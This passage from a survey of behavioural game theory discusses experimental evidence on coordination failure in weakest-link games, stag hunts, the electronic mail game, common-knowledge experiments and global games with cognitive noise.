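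Crawford concluded from a statistical model of these experiments that players' uncertainty about one another was high at first and fell to zero as they learned. By then, it had already pushed the group towards a particular equilibrium. In the large weakest-link groups, people could eventually predict very well that the others would choose effort 1.

### Imprecise choices

Strategic uncertainty accounts for the effect of size, so a computational explanation has to add something else, perhaps noise in people's choices. Suppose all fifteen people intend to choose 7, but each slips to a lower number 5 percent of the time. The chance that the other fourteen all choose 7 is then 49 percent, and someone who calculates perfectly should choose a number below 7. Slips could therefore start a decline, but fear of slips would have the same effect even if nobody slipped.

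Noise might also explain why people respond to the cost of effort. In the formula above, any cost between 0 and 0.20 leaves the same seven equilibria, so the equilibria alone don't explain why behaviour would change. Yet Goeree and Holt, whose experiments Devetag and Ortmann review, found that groups of two and three reached the best equilibrium much more often when effort cost less. A model with noisy choices predicts this, because players make costly mistakes less often. But strategic uncertainty predicts it too. If effort costs 0.05 a unit, a player in a pair needs to be only 25 percent confident that the partner will choose higher effort before doing the same. If it costs 0.15, the player needs to be 75 percent confident.

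Stag hunts provide a better test, because the loss from a mistake can vary while the confidence a player needs stays the same. In the stag hunt described earlier, hare yields 3 or 2, and a player needs to be more than 2/3 sure that the other will hunt stag to choose it too. If hare instead yields 3.5 when the other player hunts stag and 1 otherwise, the break-even point is still 2/3, but the loss from every mistake is halved. For instance, a player who sees a 1/2 probability that the other will hunt stag gives up an average of 0.25 by choosing stag, instead of 0.50.

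Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three stag hunts of this kind. All three had the same break-even point, but the gain from choosing the better option was in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.6. Devetag and Ortmann report that behaviour settled down faster when the gain was larger, and that smaller penalties favoured the efficient outcome. A player who always chose the exact best reply to a given belief would behave the same way in all three games.

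This is the clearest case here of imprecision having an effect beyond that of strategic uncertainty. The imprecision also helps the players, because people who respond weakly to small payoff differences are slower to stop choosing stag. The result doesn't show exactly how the imprecision works, because players who expected others to respond to the stakes may also have had different beliefs in the three games.

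Other stag hunt experiments are harder to reconcile. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) found no difference between two games when players could not communicate. But the gains from choosing correctly in those games were in the ratio 1:0.8, a much smaller difference than in the experiment by Battalio and his co-authors, so a weak effect would have been easy to miss. Schmidt, Shupp, Walker and Ostrom (2003) found that players responded to changes in risk dominance but not payoff dominance. Most choices in every treatment were still payoff-dominant.

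### A model with one mental sample

Nobandegani and Shultz explain imprecise choice using simulated players who imagine a single result before deciding. The players are more likely to imagine a result if it is probable or would bring a large gain or loss. This is a reasonable way to use a very small sample, since overlooking a large loss would do more harm than overlooking a small one.

In one example, stag pays 10 or 0, and hare always pays 7. A level-1 player thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either. Compared with hare, stag gains 3 if the other player also chooses stag and loses 7 if not, so the loss comes to mind more often. By the model's formulas, a level-1 player chooses stag about 29 percent of the time. A level-2 player expects this and chooses stag only about 14 percent of the time. The model thus reproduces the shift towards safety when people have more time to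 think. It also reproduces Poulsen and Sonntag's finding that time pressure made no difference in pure coordination games, but that in Battle of the Sexes, people with time to deliberate moved from their own favourite towards their partner's.

The model's predictions correlated more strongly with the results of seven stag hunts from experiments by Battalio and co-authors and by Schmidt and co-authors (0.93) than with those of six games from older experiments (0.85). Nobandegani and Shultz did not tune the model's settings to either set. A high correlation means that the predicted rates rise and fall with the observed ones, but the predictions could still all be too high or too low.

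The model covers games that two people play once, so it doesn't directly address the collapse of large groups, but we can work out roughly what it would predict. Suppose players in a group of 15 can choose only 1 or 7. A level-1 player thinks there is a 1 in 16,384 chance that the other fourteen all choose 7, and so will almost never choose 7. In a pair, the same player chooses 7 a little under half the time. But mental sampling doesn't help explain why size matters, because a level-1 player who calculated exactly would also choose 1 in the large group. With or without sampling, the model also predicts that a large group will collapse in the first round, whereas the students in Texas began with widely spread choices and took several rounds to reach the bottom.

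### Avoiding losses

Fear of losing money, another possible reason to avoid high effort, doesn't explain the original result very well, because the worst possible payoff was a gain of 0.10. People might still have felt that anything below the safe 0.70 was a loss. Compared with effort 1, choosing 7 gains 0.60 if everyone else does the same and loses 0.60 if the minimum is 1. If losses feel twice as bad as equal gains, the confidence a player needs that everyone else will choose 7 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. That is a large change in a pair, but in a group of 15 it raises how likely each of the others must be to choose 7 only from about 95 to 97 percent, so group size still matters far more than the dislike of losses.

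Under other conditions, avoiding losses helps groups coordinate. Cachon and Camerer (1996) charged people a fixed fee to play. If the fee is 0.90, effort 1 is certain to lose 0.20, and only efforts of 4 or more could make a profit. The fee lowers every payoff by the same amount, so a calculating player has no direct reason to respond to it. But if people expect one another to avoid certain losses, they can rule out low efforts, so a habit that looks like a bias reduces strategic uncertainty. Devetag and Ortmann report that such fees led groups to the best equilibrium, but they found only weak evidence for the same effect in stag hunts.

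### Ability, complexity and age

If poor reasoning caused the collapse, more able or experienced players should avoid it. The students in Texas reached the bottom faster the second time, so experience didn't help them. Crawford adds that the pattern persists, and may even grow stronger, when people learn to anticipate it. There is little direct evidence on cognitive ability in weakest-link games. In the stag-hunt variant discussed earlier, Hanaki and colleagues found that high scorers on a reasoning test did clearly better only when their partner was a reliable computer program.

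Another way to test for a limit on reasoning is to make the game more complex. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2001) gave people 101 effort levels instead of seven, and made pay depend on the second- or fourth-lowest effort in groups of five or seven. The payoff table was much larger, but players still tended to try higher effort levels. With small steps, players lose less money when they test whether others will follow, which may outweigh the extra complexity. But the experiment also had twice as many rounds, and Devetag and Ortmann think the longer horizon may have contributed. People's first choices varied with group size, and varied even more with whether the second- or fourth-lowest effort counted, so at least some of them anticipated the problem before playing.

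Evidence from children and teenagers supports this. In 2009, pupils aged 9 to 18 in seven schools in Tyrol, Austria, played a weakest-link game with two options, once in pairs and once in groups of five. The low option always paid 8 points. In one version, the high option paid 9 if everyone chose it and 1 if anyone did not. Two other versions each changed one of these payoffs. The table below covers the 727 pupils who passed a comprehension check. Its second and fourth columns show how confident a player must be that each other player will choose the high option for it to be worth choosing.

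| High option pays | Needed in a pair | Chose high in a pair | Needed in a group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 1 | 88% | 18% | 97% |
| 9 or 5 | 75% | 25% | 93% |
| 13 or 1 | 58% | 52% | 87% |

Better incentives made a large difference in pairs, where they lowered the confidence a player needed in the other's choosing high to a plausible level. In groups of five, only 12 percent chose the high option overall, and changing the payoffs had no reliable effect. Even in the most favourable version for pairs, a player who knew how often others chose high would have done slightly better by choosing low. Strategic uncertainty predicts these results even if players' reasoning has no limits.

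Age had no reliable effect on how often pupils chose the high option. Age is an imperfect measure of reasoning ability, especially since other experiments suggest that strategic thinking changes little during the teenage years. Older pupils seemed to act more consistently on their expectations. Among those who expected their partner to choose high, 41 percent of the youngest and 72 percent of the oldest chose high themselves. The younger children may have been worse at working out the best reply, but the experimenters asked only which choice each pupil expected, not how sure the pupil was. A child who was 70 percent sure that the partner would choose high would have been right to choose low in two of the three versions.

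### How common failure is

In a 2003 survey of behavioural game theory, Colin Camerer listed "Coordination failure is common" among the basic conclusions of the research. Devetag and Ortmann consider it the exception. They don't dispute the original collapse, which several other research teams reproduced with groups of six to fourteen, but they argue that the early experiments combined many conditions that make coordination difficult, and that changing almost any of them helps.

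Lowering the cost of effort or making groups smaller can help players coordinate on a better outcome. When Brandts and Cooper raised the payoff of the best equilibrium without changing the payoff of the worst, groups succeeded more often. Berninghaus and Ehrhart spread roughly the same total earnings over more rounds, so that each failed attempt to raise the minimum cost less. This also helped, although not every group reached the best equilibrium. Seeing everyone's choices seems to help small groups, but the evidence is mixed. Communication, advice and gradual growth in group size can also help.

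Their most striking example is a stag hunt experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000). People in groups of eight played 75 rounds in pairs, with slightly different payoffs and shuffled labels each time. In the last ten rounds, about 90 percent of choices were efficient when hare was risk dominant, and almost all were efficient when it was not. The changing games may have encouraged people to look for a general rule, such as "choose the option with the best joint result", instead of copying what happened last time. They also seem closer to ordinary life, where people rarely face exactly the same decision over and over.

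Devetag and Ortmann also argue that many of the changes that help, such as letting people talk or observe one another, make experiments more realistic. This is a good reason to doubt that the collapse in Texas is typical of everyday coordination. But we can know how to prevent failure without knowing how often it happens, and they acknowledge that researchers have rarely matched the conditions in these experiments to measurements outside the laboratory.

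Their view is better supported for pairs and small groups with lasting relationships than for large groups. If a task needs every member of a large group, effort is costly, and the members cannot communicate, the evidence favours Camerer's summary. Having few players is not always enough, since most of the pupils in Tyrol chose the low option when paired with a stranger for a single game.

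## Acting together when messages can get lost

Large groups fail in the weakest-link game because nobody can be sure what everyone else will do. Two perfect reasoners can also fail to coordinate, even when one can send the other a plan and the other can reply to agree. If each message has even a tiny chance of getting lost, they can exchange dozens of messages and still not risk acting on the plan, though people who reason less thoroughly may do better.

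### Why no number of confirmations is enough

Ann and Bob are generals whose armies are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but the enemy will rout whoever attacks alone. Ann sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn, but the enemy might capture him on the way. If he gets through, Bob knows the plan, but Ann doesn't know that he knows, so she might stay in camp. Bob therefore sends back a confirmation. He can't tell whether it arrived, so he doesn't know whether Ann will attack. If it did arrive, Ann can send a confirmation of her own, but then she won't know whether Bob received it. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem.

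Suppose the generals had a plan in which they sometimes attack because of the messages, but neither ever attacks alone. Say five is the smallest number of deliveries after which they attack. Whoever sends the fifth message can't tell whether it arrives, so attacks either way. If it doesn't arrive, the other general must attack too, because neither ever attacks alone. But then they attack after four deliveries, so five wasn't the smallest number. The same argument works for any other number, so a perfectly safe attack can't depend on messages. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2025) gives a similar proof for two trekkers who use an unreliable phone network to agree to turn back from a summit.

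Each delivered message adds a layer of knowledge. A fact is shared knowledge to depth one if everyone knows it, to depth two if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, but messages that might get lost supply only finitely many.

Delay is less harmful than loss, but by the usual definition it can still prevent common knowledge. If a message is certain to arrive but might take either one second or two, the players never come to know it at the same moment. Taken literally, this definition implies that two people who shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it, since each perceives the handshake after a slightly different lag. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, propose a definition that doesn't require a shared moment. Under their definition, Ann knows when she sends a message that Bob will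 know its content when he receives it, Bob knows when he receives it that Ann knew this when she sent it, and so on.

In one example, a general learns around noon that conditions will be right for an attack at sundown, and sends the other general an emissary who is sure to arrive within two hours. Each general needs an hour to prepare. It is an equilibrium for the first to start preparing when the emissary leaves and the second to start when he arrives, even though they never have common knowledge in the usual sense. The new definition of common knowledge does not help if the emissary might never arrive.

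### The electronic mail game

The argument about the generals assumes that they insist on certainty, but most people would accept a 1 percent risk for a large enough gain. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that two generals who are willing to take such risks can fail as well. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, uses a simple version of Rubinstein's electronic mail game. The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only Ann learns which. If the enemy is strong, any general who attacks loses 2. If the enemy is weak, the payoffs are:

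| Weak enemy | Bob attacks | Bob stays |
|---|---|---|
| Ann attacks | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Ann stays | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt in which a general should attack only if the chance that the other will attack is above 2/3.

If the enemy is weak, Ann's computer sends a message to Bob's, which sends back a confirmation. Ann's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost with probability e. The generals can't influence the exchange. When it stops, each general sees how many messages their own computer sent and decides whether to attack.

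Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message failed, which has probability e, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − e)e. The probability that her own message failed is therefore

e / [e + (1 − e)e] = 1 / (2 − e)

When a message gets no reply, the probability that the message itself was lost is always more than half, because the other explanation requires the message to arrive and then the reply to be lost. If e, the chance that any given message is lost, is 1 percent, this probability is 50.25 percent. The same calculation applies to any later message that gets no reply.

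We can now work upwards from the lowest counts:

1. If Ann's count is 0, she knows that the enemy is strong, so she stays.
2. If Bob's count is 0, either the enemy is strong or Ann's first message failed. The probability that the enemy is strong is 1/(1 + e), or about 99 percent when e is 1 percent, so Bob stays.
3. If Ann's count is 1, Bob's count is probably 0, in which case he stays. Even if he would attack with a count of 1, attacking would earn Ann only −2 × 0.5025 + 1 × 0.4975, or about −0.51, so she stays.
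4. If Bob's count is 1, Ann's count is probably also 1, in which case she stays by step 3. Bob therefore stays too.
5. If Ann's count is 2, Bob's count is probably 1, and she stays by the same reasoning as before.

The same reasoning applies however high the counts go. With counts of 50, both generals know that the enemy is weak, and each knows that the other knows it, through dozens of layers. But each still thinks it more likely than not that the other is one step behind, and the argument has shown that a general one step behind will stay. The generals therefore never attack. If e were exactly zero, they could attack whenever the enemy was weak, but even a failure rate of one in a million prevents this.

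*Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari 2022) works through the same induction with a gain of 2 and a loss of 4. The ratio of the loss to the gain matters more than the exact numbers. If the loss from attacking alone were less than (1 − e) times the gain from a joint attack, Ann would be willing to attack at step 3 as long as Bob would attack with a count of 1, and the induction would fail.

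### How confirmations make things worse

The generals would do better with less information. Suppose Ann's computer sends a single message and Bob's never replies. When the enemy is weak, Ann can attack because she is 99 percent sure that Bob has received the message, and Bob can attack if he receives it. The attack then succeeds 99 percent of the time.

Rubinstein pointed out that the generals can coordinate if the number of messages is capped. The sender of the last permitted message doesn't expect a reply, so silence no longer suggests that the message was lost. But the induction still rules out attacking earlier, so both generals attack only if every message arrives. This happens 90 percent of the time with a cap of ten messages and 37 percent of the time with a cap of a hundred.

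With unlimited messages, the generals might try to ignore everything after the first. Ann would attack whenever the enemy was weak, and Bob would attack whenever he heard from her. Against a weak enemy, Ann would earn 0.97 on average and Bob 0.99, whereas both earn nothing under perfect reasoning. But about 2 percent of the time, Ann would see no reply to her first message, and attacking would then seem not worth the risk. If she doesn't attack in those cases, Bob no longer wants to attack with a count of 1, and the plan fails. A limit on Ann's reasoning that kept her from considering this rare case would make both generals better off.

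### Reasoners who stop early

Rubinstein doubted that the result describes how people behave, and suggested that it conflicts with intuition because "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning". Strzalecki showed what could happen if the generals reason through only a limited number of steps.

Suppose level-0 generals always attack. A level-1 Ann then stays only if she knows that the enemy is strong, and a level-1 Bob stays only if he has heard nothing. Now suppose Ann is at level 2 and has a count of 1. Bob has probably heard nothing, in which case he will stay if he is at level 1 and attack if he is at level 0. If Ann thinks he is at level 1 with probability q, the chance that he stays is q/(2 − e). She should attack if this chance is below 1/3, which happens when q is below (2 − e)/3, or just under 2/3.

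In the level-k model, Ann is certain that Bob is exactly one level below her, so q is 1 and she stays. At level k, she attacks if her message count is above k/2, so she needs one more message for every two levels she goes up. Bob attacks if his count is above (k − 1)/2. Generals at any given level can therefore coordinate after finitely many messages, but no single number of messages is enough for every level.

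Strzalecki's main theorem covers people who expect others to be spread over many lower levels, as in cognitive hierarchy theory. The same number of messages is then enough for everyone to attack, however deeply they reason. Suppose everyone above level 7 thinks that at least half of the others are at level 7 or below, and generals at level 7 or below attack with a count of 4. A level-20 Ann with a count of 5 knows that Bob's count is 4 or 5. The chance that his count is 4 and he reasons deeply enough to stay is at most about one in four, so she attacks.

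Even a perfect reasoner will attack under these conditions if perfect reasoners make up less than a third of the population and know it. Relaxing one general's limit therefore may not change anything, because beliefs about other people's limits still sustain the plan. If everybody's limit were relaxed and everybody knew it, coordination would fail again.

The theorem depends heavily on what level-0 players do. If they choose at random, as many level-k models assume, nobody at a higher level attacks, however many messages they receive. For the result to hold in this game, level-0 players must attack more than two-thirds of the time. Strzalecki also considers level-0 players who stay until they have seen a fixed number of messages and then attack, which seems a more natural description of someone who doesn't think hard. The theorem still holds with these players, but the willingness to attack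 comes from the assumption about level 0, and limited reasoning only preserves it.

People might also fail to distinguish some of the steps, rather than stopping after a few. Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, calls this rough induction. In one example, a counter cannot display 18, so it stays on 17 for two turns and then jumps to 19. Suppose Ann has this counter, both generals know about the fault, and Bob plans to attack if his count is at least 17. When Ann sees 17, four situations are possible, all about equally likely, and Bob's count is below 17 in only one. With the payoffs above, a three-quarters chance of Bob attacking is enough for Ann to attack too. Bob can then safely attack with a count of 17, and both can attack at every higher count. A single gap stops the induction, even for generals who later see their exact count.

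Dulleck found that this also works if a player only becomes more likely to lose track as the messages pile up. But his proof assumes that the probability of losing track is itself common knowledge, which is a strong assumption for people with limited attention. Blurring also fails if both players count in blocks of the same size and the blocks overlap in a particular way, because each is again too likely to be one step ahead of the other. Binmore and Samuelson, whose work Dulleck discusses, reached a similar conclusion by considering the effort of paying attention to messages. In their evolutionary model, a population can settle on acting after enough messages.

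Strzalecki describes an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, on how people play the electronic mail game. Subjects repeatedly played a version with a cap on the number of messages, changing partners each time. In the early repetitions very few people stayed, and nobody stayed after seeing six or more messages. As they gained experience, they waited for more and more messages, until they required more than the cap allowed and coordination became impossible.

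Experience made coordination worse here. Strzalecki suggests that it may have led people to reason more deeply or to think that others were doing so. People who had attacked alone a few times may also have become cautious. The cap on messages makes the collapse more surprising, because games with a last message can have an equilibrium in which players act on it.

### Recognising common knowledge

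People don't have to build common knowledge one layer at a time. If Ann and Bob see a car crash while standing next to each other, each can see that the other sees it, which justifies any number of further layers. In 2014, the psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people treat such public information differently when deciding whether to cooperate. They ran four experiments with a total of 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants imagined being a butcher or a baker, as the Harvard Gazette's *understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes. They could work alone for a sure return, or try to work together, which paid more if the other did the same.

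The participants learned about the opportunity privately (private knowledge), through a messenger who also told them something about what the other person knew (shared knowledge), or from a loudspeaker that both could hear (common knowledge). New Savanna's blog post *Common/mutual knowledge in the laboratory* (2015) quotes Thomas's summary of the results, in which about 15 percent tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, 50 percent when they had shared knowledge and 85 percent when they had common knowledge. At those rates, two randomly chosen participants would mismatch about a quarter of the time with either private or common knowledge, but half the time with shared knowledge. Shared knowledge can therefore be worse than private knowledge if a mismatch leads to a large loss.

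Bolander and colleagues note that attempts to cooperate in these market experiments did not vary with the payoffs, which suggests that participants were not calculating how confident they needed to be. They seem to have recognised the public announcement as a signal to act.

In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) studied what people infer from such signals. In their first study, 60 people read about two characters who both knew about an event, such as a car crash, and rated how certain they were that one character held various beliefs. When the two had witnessed the event together, average certainty was 88 out of 100 for the belief that it had happened, and 76, 74 and 73 for beliefs with two, four and six layers of knowledge about knowledge. Certainty hardly fell between two layers and six, although people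 find sentences with that many layers very hard to follow.

The researchers then showed participants an incomprehensible sentence with 18 layers and asked whether the character had reason to believe it. In a second study, with 57 people who watched cartoon videos, 89.5 percent said yes when the event was public. When each character had seen the event without seeing the other character, 17.5 percent still said yes, although the correct answer was no. The participants judged characters in stories and had no money at stake, so the studies don't show how people would act. But they suggest that a limit on following nested beliefs isn't a major obstacle when an event is clearly public, and that some people infer common knowledge when there is none.

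### When people have to work out what is shared

Bolander and colleagues tested this mistake in a game where players aren't told how deep their shared knowledge is. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen for coffee, but if either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices. The worst outcome is for one to go to the canteen and the other to their office.

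Someone who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but their colleague might arrive at 9:00, which is too late. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but the colleague might arrive at 8:50 and think the other person could arrive at 9:00. Arriving another ten minutes earlier adds a layer of shared knowledge, but it never becomes common knowledge that both have time.

A pair can be sure of matching only if both always go to their offices. If Ann went to the canteen at 8:30, Bob would have to go there at 8:40 in case she had. Ann would then have to go at 8:50, and Bob at 9:00, when the canteen is no longer allowed.

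In the main experiment, 680 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk started with $10 and played up to ten rounds. They also stated how certain they were that their colleague would make the same choice. For those who claimed the highest certainty, meeting in the canteen cost 1 cent, both going to their offices cost 2 cents, and a mismatch cost $9.21. Two players who always went to their offices could therefore each keep $9.80. In two further experiments, 80 and 42 students at the Technical University of Denmark played up to 30 rounds for imaginary money.

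The online players kept an average of only $2.36, and 14 percent of pairs finished ten rounds with money left. Across the three experiments, about 90 percent of people went to the canteen at 8:40 and about 50 percent at 8:50. When one member of a pair arrived at 8:50, the two mismatched almost half the time. The students lost less per round but followed much the same pattern. Players did not learn to avoid mismatches. Online players became slightly more cautious after a mismatch, but later mismatches then happened at earlier arrival times.

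Although players earned little, each choice of the canteen was not necessarily a mistake. A player who arrived at 8:40 was equally likely to meet someone from 8:30, who almost always went to the canteen, or someone from 8:50, who went about half the time. Going to the canteen would therefore have matched the other player's choice about three times in four. A perfect reasoner who went to the office every morning would have done badly, because nearly everyone else who arrived early went to the canteen. As in Strzalecki's model, the best choice depended on the limits of the other players' reasoning.

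The players' certainty is better evidence of a reasoning error. The scoring rule reduced the penalty for a mismatch if a player reported being unsure, so players who understood the risk at 8:50 could have protected much of their money. Players were less certain at 8:50 than at earlier times, but still far more certain than their success rate justified.

After the game, the researchers asked players what time would be safe for going to the canteen if they could agree on one beforehand. An agreement would remove most of the doubt about the other person's plans, so this question comes close to testing reasoning alone. About 75 percent named a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that no such time exists. The wording may have encouraged people to name a time, although "There is no such time" was one of the options. In response to another question, 89 percent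 said that when a player arrives at 8:10, it is common knowledge that both arrived before 9:00. Some of them may have understood "common knowledge" only in its everyday sense.

Bolander and colleagues also wanted to rule out the possibility that players simply liked coffee, or that online players doubted whether their partners had seen the same rules. They read the rules of an equivalent game with numbered cards and coloured stones aloud to 12 students. Players who mismatched lost everything they had earned. Only about 20 percent took the risk at the card equivalent to 8:50, but more than 90 percent took it at the equivalent of 8:30. In interviews, most said that a safe cut-off existed, and only one doubted this from the start.

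The same habit of stopping after a few steps helps players in the electronic mail game and hurts them in the canteen game because the odds are so different. If messages fail 1 percent of the time and the generals act on the first message, Ann attacks alone in only one case in a hundred, and she would still gain on average if she attacked alone in up to a third of cases. In the canteen game, even a pair who both went to the canteen whenever they arrived before 9:00 would mismatch in one round out of six. Meeting there saves each of them only a cent compared with going to their offices, so for players who claim the highest certainty, the risk is worth taking only if they mismatch less than about once in 900 rounds.

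## Investing together when everyone sees the same number

Two people can each be unsure what the other knows even when no messages are lost and both see the same number. If each misjudges the number's size slightly, neither can be sure how large it looks to the other. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) measured how much these errors affect coordination.

In the game, two players each decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets a number of points that both players can see and that changes from round to round.

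| Own payoff | Other invests | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 63 | 47 |
| Do not invest | number shown | number shown |

If the number is below 47, investing is better whatever the other player does, and if it is above 63, not investing is better. Between 47 and 63, the game is a stag hunt in which the number determines the payoff from the safe choice, not investing. It is an equilibrium for both players to invest and also for neither to invest, so equilibrium analysis alone can't predict what people will do when the number is, say, 58.

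### How a small error leaves one equilibrium

In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a little private uncertainty about the payoffs can remove this ambiguity. In a global game, each player sees the relevant number with their own small random error. Suppose Ann and Bob play the investment game this way, and that they considered all numbers about equally likely before looking.

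1. A player who sees a number well above 63 doesn't invest.
2. Suppose Ann sees 63. Bob is equally likely to see a higher or a lower number, and if he sees a higher one he won't invest. The chance that he invests is therefore at most 1/2, which makes investing worth at most (63 + 47)/2 = 55 to Ann. She doesn't invest, because she can get about 63 by staying out.
3. The same is true if Ann sees a number slightly below 63. Bob can work this out and so can Ann, which rules out investing at slightly lower numbers again. The argument continues down to 55, where staying out stops being better.
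4. A similar argument works upwards from 47. A player who sees 47 thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to invest, so investing is worth at least 55. This argument also stops at 55.

The only rule that survives is to invest below 55 and stay out above it. Without errors, step 2 would fail because Ann would know that Bob also saw 63. As with the lost messages in the electronic mail game, a small doubt spreads from cases where the choice is obvious to cases where it isn't. The cutoff of 55 is also where staying out becomes risk dominant.

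Under this rule, the players mismatch only when they see numbers on opposite sides of 55, which is rare if the errors are small. But when the number is 60, they both stay out and earn 60, although they could have earned 63 by investing together.

### Misjudging a number in plain view

Most experiments on global games create the errors by giving each player a different hint. Frydman and Nunnari argue that the mind also produces errors of its own, which they call cognitive noise. In 1967 the psychologists Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people who had to quickly choose the larger of two digits made more mistakes when the digits were closer together. People can read "54" aloud correctly, but they seem to rely on a vaguer sense of size when they compare it with another amount.

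According to the efficient coding hypothesis, people adapt this limited precision to the numbers they usually see. A gauge with twenty marks can distinguish 54 from 55 if it covers 45 to 65, but not if it covers 5 to 95. Similarly, someone used to a wide range of numbers should perceive each one less precisely.

In Frydman and Nunnari's model, the typical error is proportional to the standard deviation, s, of the numbers a person has seen. The probability of investing is

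Φ[(55 − number) / (w × s)]

where w measures the person's imprecision and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 1/2 at zero and rises towards 1. People should therefore invest less often as the number rises, and the decline should be more gradual for people who have seen a wide range of numbers.

### The same games with a different history

To test this, Frydman and Nunnari recruited 300 people in the UK to play 300 rounds online. Players got a new random partner each round and didn't learn what their partners had chosen. The numbers averaged 55 in both groups, but their variance was 20 in one and 400 in the other. The researchers excluded the first 30 rounds and a small share of very fast responses, then compared the groups only in rounds where the number was between 47 and 63. This left 50,129 decisions about the same set of games by people with different histories.

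As the model predicts, the narrow-range group responded more sharply to the number. For each extra point, the share investing fell by about 6 percentage points in the narrow-range group and by 4 in the wide-range group. The two players made the same choice in 63.8 percent of games in the narrow-range group, compared with 60.5 percent in the wide-range group.

The effect on coordination is statistically clear but small. Every pair would have matched if everyone had followed the 55 rule without error, and the twentyfold reduction in variance closed only 3.3 points of the 39.5-point gap to that outcome. The comparison slightly favours the wide-range group, because fewer of its numbers were close to 55, where matching is hardest, but adjusting for this made the difference only moderately larger.

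Better perception might help more than this experiment suggests, because it changed people's precision only indirectly. Earlier research found that people can take about 200 rounds to adapt fully to a new range of numbers, and the difference in responsiveness between the two groups grew over time.

Practice doesn't seem to explain the difference. The narrow-range group saw each number between 47 and 63 more often, but the difference remained when Frydman and Nunnari compared decisions by people who had seen the same number equally often before. The wide-range group also took longer to decide, which fits the idea that they found the numbers harder to judge.

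### Errors in perceiving and errors in choosing

In quantal response equilibrium, another common model of imperfect players, people perceive the payoffs exactly but sometimes choose the worse option, especially when the difference in payoff is small. They correctly anticipate how often others will do the same. The model predicts a gradual decline in investing, but gives no reason for past numbers to matter.

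Level-k reasoning gives no such reason either. A level-1 player expects the partner to choose at random, which makes investing worth 55 on average, so the player invests when the number is below 55. Players at every higher level do the same. Level-k reasoning predicts the same cutoff as cognitive noise, so finding that people switch near 55 doesn't help distinguish the two.

Frydman and Nunnari fitted each model to the data by adjusting a single constant. The table shows the percentage of people each fitted model predicts would invest at two numbers. The first row comes from straight lines fitted to people's actual choices.

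| | 50, narrow range | 50, wide range | 60, narrow range | 60, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 89 | 82 | 27 | 42 |
| Cognitive noise | 85 | 59 | 15 | 41 |
| Level-k | 79 | 79 | 21 | 21 |
| Quantal response | 67 | 67 | 33 | 33 |

The cognitive noise model fits the data best overall, and it is the only one that predicts a difference between the groups. But it greatly exaggerates that difference when the number is 50. Its fitted constant implies that people in the wide-range group typically misjudged numbers by about 21 points, which is hard to reconcile with 82 percent of them investing at 50. The proof that there is only one equilibrium requires small errors, and the fitted errors are too large for it to apply to the narrow-range group. The 55 rule is still an equilibrium, however.

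People also invested in 58.9 percent of decisions, while all three models predict about half. The results are good evidence that past numbers affect how precisely people respond to new ones, but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

### Playing with a predictable computer

In a second experiment, 100 new people played the game with a computer, using the wide range of numbers. They knew the computer would invest only when the number was below 55, so their best choice was to do the same. When the number was between 47 and 63, they departed from this rule in 15.2 percent of decisions, compared with 31.8 percent for people playing with humans. Frydman and Nunnari attribute the errors made with the computer to cognitive noise, and the additional errors made with humans to other doubts about human partners. They therefore estimate that about half of the noise in behaviour is cognitive.

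The estimate is rough. Including numbers outside the 47–63 range changes the rates to 11.8 and 17.7 percent, which would make the cognitive share two-thirds. Some errors with the computer may also have been unrelated to perception. Errors were most common near 55, as the theory predicts, but the fitted error rates were still about 12 or 13 percent when the number was 47 or 63. Inattention could explain many of these errors, because only one of the 300 rounds counted for pay and looking carefully at any one number was worth a fraction of a penny.

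The estimate could also be too low, because the computer never misjudged a number. People playing with it had no reason to worry about their partner's perception, but people playing with a human may have worried, and cognitive noise could account for some of that. People do seem to be aware that others can misjudge numbers. In a third experiment, 300 people judged whether numbers were above or below 55, and they expected others to make more mistakes with 54 than with 47.

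### Why noise is not the same as coordination failure

Even if half of the noise is cognitive, half of the coordination failures may not be, because Frydman and Nunnari count any departure from the 55 rule as noise. If the number is 60 and both players invest, that counts as two noisy decisions, although the players have coordinated on the better equilibrium. If neither invests, there is no noise and their measure counts the result as coordination, although both would have earned more if both had invested.

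Halving the noise would also prevent less than half of mismatches. If each player independently departs from the rule with probability e, they mismatch with probability 2e(1 − e). This is 43 percent when e is 31.8 percent and 26 percent when e is 15.2 percent, a drop of about two-fifths.

With human partners, some departures from the 55 rule may be deliberate. Nobody told those players about the rule, and a player who expects the partner to aim for the better outcome has a good reason to invest at 58.

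### When players really do see different numbers

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) studied a game based on speculative attacks, in which traders can force a central bank to devalue its currency if enough of them sell it. Groups of 15 students chose between a safe payment and a risky option. The risky option paid an amount, Y, if enough students chose it, and nothing otherwise. Fewer students were needed when Y was higher. In some sessions everyone saw Y, and in others each student saw a private hint about Y that could be off by up to 10.

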